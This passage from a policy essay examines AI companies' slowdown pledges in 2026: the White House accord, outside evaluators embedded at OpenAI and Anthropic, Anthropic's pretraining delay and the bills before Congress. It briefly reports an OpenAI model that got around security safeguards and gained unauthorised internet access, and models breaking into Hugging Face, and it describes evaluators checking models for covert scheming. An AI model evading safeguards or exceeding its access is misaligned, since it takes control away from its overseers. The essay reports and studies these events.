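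The suppliers would risk far more by using this leverage than by hosting a summit. The Netherlands would lose export earnings, South Korea depends on American troops, and either country could face retaliation from Washington or Beijing. Each would be safer if the other acted too, so a joint conditional commitment among the suppliers might have a lower threshold than separate ones. The group is small enough to negotiate in private and would not need the consent of the states it meant to restrain.

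The autonomous weapons campaign may test the middle-power argument sooner. Løvold thinks serious governments must now work outside the CCW, as Canada did in 1996. If the 98 states write their own treaty, its membership will probably grow quickly. Its effect should be judged by whether countries that build these weapons, such as Türkiye, Israel or Ukraine, change what they deploy.

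## What signers did afterwards

The treaty banning nuclear weapons has removed no warheads, because no nuclear power has joined it. Many signers of AI pledges, by contrast, are the companies that build AI, so their pledges could directly affect training runs. The record of whether they have done so begins in 2023.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

No developer announced a pause after the open letter of March 2023 asked for one lasting at least six months. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November. Stability AI, whose chief executive had also signed, released a language model in April. Neither company broke the letter's terms, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, but both had joined the race that the letter was meant to interrupt.

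Sam Altman of OpenAI criticised the letter, but he also told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have gone six months without training the kind of system the letter described. If Altman had signed, observers might have concluded that he kept a promise, even though OpenAI would have done nothing differently.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as letting outsiders test their models and protecting the weights of unreleased ones. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies against a rubric based on the commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored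 highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. For protecting model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

This method credits only what a company publishes, so a zero for security may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. The scores also describe what companies did after 2023 without showing how much of it they would have done anyway.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies came closer to committing to restraint. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. They scored between 8 and 35 percent, and a framework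 combining the best features of all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. The companies generally did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development, though pausing was the part of the promise that involved restraint. The grades cover only the documents, so a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice.

Anthropic's policy included a pause clause from 2023 until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. During that time, the company always judged its safeguards good enough to continue. The company said it made the change because its rivals were moving fast, it needed government help with security, tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

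### Why high compliance can mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may comply with treaties because most treaties require little. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaty obligations even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his co-authors measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a deeper agreement, each party gains more by cheating, so the penalty has to be larger to deter it.

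Suppose an AI developer normally tests a new model for 28 days before using it in research. If it promises to wait 14 days, it will keep the promise without changing what it does. If it promises to wait 60 days, it must give up 32 days of use and may sometimes break the promise. An auditor who reported only compliance would rate the 14-day promise higher, even though a developer that broke the 60-day promise by a week would still have waited 25 days longer than usual.

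Political scientists have found the same difficulty in real agreements. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that most of them kept this promise, and concluded that signing constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments that signed were already the least likely to impose restrictions. Once she allowed for this, her estimate of signing's effect was much smaller.

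Endorsements can be what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers lose nothing by making, that bind nobody and that listeners cannot check. Cheap talk can still be useful when speakers have no reason to mislead, as when two people arrange where to meet. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that cheap talk may convey nothing even when everyone would be better off cooperating.

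The earlier tipping game with six developers shows why. Each developer that restrains itself gives every developer a benefit of 1. A developer that carries on earns 5 if all five rivals restrain themselves and nothing if none do. It therefore wants its rivals to believe that it will slow down, so that they will too. A developer that intends to slow down earns 7 if its rivals join it and loses 3 if they do not, so it also wants them to believe that it will slow down. Both would publish the same endorsement, and a rival reading it could not tell which kind of developer had published it.

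People in laboratory experiments often cooperate more after talking, so endorsements may still have some influence. But a company can distinguish itself from insincere rivals only by doing something they would be unwilling to copy. The September 12 statements by the heads of four AI companies did little to distinguish the companies in this way, apart from the promises Amodei and Altman made about evaluators. The companies' actions over the next 11 weeks are better evidence of whether they were sincere.

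### The White House accord

Donald Trump, who had called the slowdown idea a conspiracy on September 14, met AI executives at the White House on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the accord that day. Duball describes its main terms in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and to give the staff who oversee them enough authority to prevent hacking. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent board-level committee review internal reports on these controls.

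The White House announced no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" because a failure would put them at risk, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also doubted that outsiders could inspect models, which he called very complex. According to Duball, he still opposed federal legislation.

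None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. This helps explain why the signers include Meta, whose chief executive had argued against pacing, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle. A stable coalition of all six is unsurprising if membership requires little of each company. Amodei said after the meeting that the companies had to work together to "win safely", while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety.

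The terms on internal controls do address a real failure. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Duball recounts that company emails showed executives asking for faster testing. A board committee that received such warnings might have acted on them. But without a penalty, a company's executives can decide how much authority the oversight staff have.

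### Assessors inside OpenAI

Altman had promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought all four were good choices and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign.

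Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

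The agreements limit what the assessors may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

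Mowshowitz concluded that this arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge. An employee can browse widely and follow up on something a colleague mentions, whereas OpenAI gives each assessor access based on what the assessment needs. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz found the first claim plausible and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

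Mowshowitz's reading is fair, though this is only the first phase and later ones could give assessors more access. The assessments also leave a gap for AI restraint, because they concern alignment and safeguards and OpenAI has not asked any of the four to check how fast it is developing new models. Amodei had called evaluators the key to verifying a slowdown, but they can do this only if they are allowed to record when training runs begin and how large they are.

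### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and protect the new model's weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

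The company also took several smaller steps, according to Constantin. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of capability teams. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September.

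Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei called this an experiment and wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. He said even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a model, which implies Anthropic had been using new models in research sooner than that. The promise therefore seems to require some change in the company's behavior, but much less than the rule he proposes for everyone.

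Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that continued smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The remaining loss could still be large, because Amodei reckons that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

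Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a delay in training its latest AI model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is a poor measure of what the delay cost, since investors may have been reacting to other news or may have thought a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster. The rise is at least weak evidence against the common assumption that any company that slows down will see its share price fall.

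Later the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they also proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. OpenAI thus responded to Anthropic's delay with an endorsement, whereas in September it had responded to Anthropic's offer of evaluators with a matching commitment. No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the following days.

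OpenAI had already slowed some of its own work. It announced a pause in August and, according to Lotz, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Both delays followed incidents in OpenAI's own laboratories. Anthropic says that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted its delay, which makes it the clearest case so far of a frontier developer slowing down before something went wrong.

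### The bills in Congress

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei also outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training or internally using a new frontier model, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, admit embedded evaluators, and observe the 60-to-90-day waiting period. The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

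By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

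The SAFE AI Act therefore comes closest to the slowdown that company staff and executives endorsed. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and Amodei feared in September that a disaster could come within six to 12 months. Trump's opposition is another obstacle. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fast technical change had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete.

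### Whether anyone slowed down

The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, by which time OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on November 18. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) titled its report *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's gains to AI's role in improving itself.

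Release dates are a poor measure of pace, however. A model that comes out in November may have finished training in the summer, so a training pause in September would affect release dates only months later. Companies can also release more models by making smaller improvements to the same one.

METR had better evidence, because Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research explained most of the change. Amodei had called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models, but Anthropic's models were still improving at this faster rate in October.

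This estimate predates the announcement of the delay, but it gives a sense of the delay's size. Suppose Anthropic advances at twice its old pace for a year but stops completely for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks it makes as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace, which is 77 percent more than it used to make in a year. The delay will slow Anthropic less than a complete stop would, because other research continues. Anthropic can therefore be slower than it planned to be in November and much faster than it was in 2025.

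Outsiders also cannot confirm when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, because Amodei announced the delay at the end of the month in which it had been due to begin. Training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as a chip shortage or a data problem. Amodei's account may well be accurate, and the transfer of more than 100 staff makes it more credible, but a company that was running late could have made the same announcement.

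Better evidence of a slowdown would need a schedule set before it began. A developer could give evaluators its planned training dates in advance, and they could report any later changes and the reasons for them. Evaluators could also record how much computing power went to each kind of work. If a company postponed pretraining but used the same chips to give its current model more reinforcement learning, its capability gains might hardly slow. Evaluators could also record when a new model first contributed to research, which would show whether the 14-day wait was real.

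METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. METR publicly said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company did not stop it from giving an unwelcome opinion. But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's estimate without seeing much of what it relied on.

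On the public evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed at least one stage of training for a limited time. There is no comparable evidence that Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI slowed anything, although Musk and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's call or its general direction in September. It is doubtful that the industry as a whole slowed, because AI's growing contribution to research was speeding up development.

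### Regulatory capture

Critics think the companies' statements serve a commercial purpose. Established firms can gain from rules they already follow and smaller competitors will struggle to afford. Anthropic has partly met David Sacks's dare to slow down without waiting for the government, since it delayed a large training run before any law required it to.

Other critics had doubted the company's sincerity before September. In June, when Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Scientific American). He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

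Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf's main objection is that an industry should not shape the system that regulates it. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic rewrote its pause clause in February, which supports his point about revision.

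Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence. He cites Anthropic's ads for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for a job at the company. If Anthropic's funders pay them equally well, he argues, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against the bleakest version of this prediction, though two months is too soon to see the effects of evaluators moving to jobs at the company.

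A leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill lent more support to the charge of regulatory capture. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was unsure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. State legislators had written some of the strictest AI rules in the country, so a company that wanted light regulation would have reason to want them overridden.

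In his second essay, Amodei took the opposite position. He wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. The essay may reflect a change of mind after criticism of the leaked draft. Which bills Anthropic's lobbyists support will be more informative, particularly if Congress offers weak federal rules in exchange for overriding state ones.

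The companies have three main replies to the charge that they are waiting for laws they do not really want. One is that an agreement to slow down could look like a cartel restricting output under antitrust law. This explains why companies might need the government's help to slow down together, but antitrust law does not stop any of them from slowing down alone. Altman acknowledged in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to Huamani and Chan.

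Even without legal obstacles, the companies would have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree will be difficult. A limit on the size of training runs would suit a company with more efficient methods, while a limit on how capable models may become would suit one that is behind.

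Another reply is that foreign rivals will not wait. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so the danger from China cannot explain why other US companies have not managed a delay that short. That danger is a stronger objection to a long delay. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips, though a critic could reply that these controls would weaken Anthropic's foreign competitors.

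The remaining reply is that voluntary texts prepare the way for binding ones. Zuckerberg told reporters after the White House meeting that the accord was "a start". This has happened before with safety frameworks. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, and within about two years California had passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which requires large developers to publish and follow them and penalizes those that don't. Duball mentions the act in describing a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

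A voluntary text can also delay binding rules by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for the federal legislation that Trump opposes. California's legislators could turn voluntary frameworks into law because no president could veto their bill, but Trump can veto a federal one. If Congress passes an AI law, the accord's promises on audits and board committees will have prepared the way for it only if the law includes them and penalizes violations.
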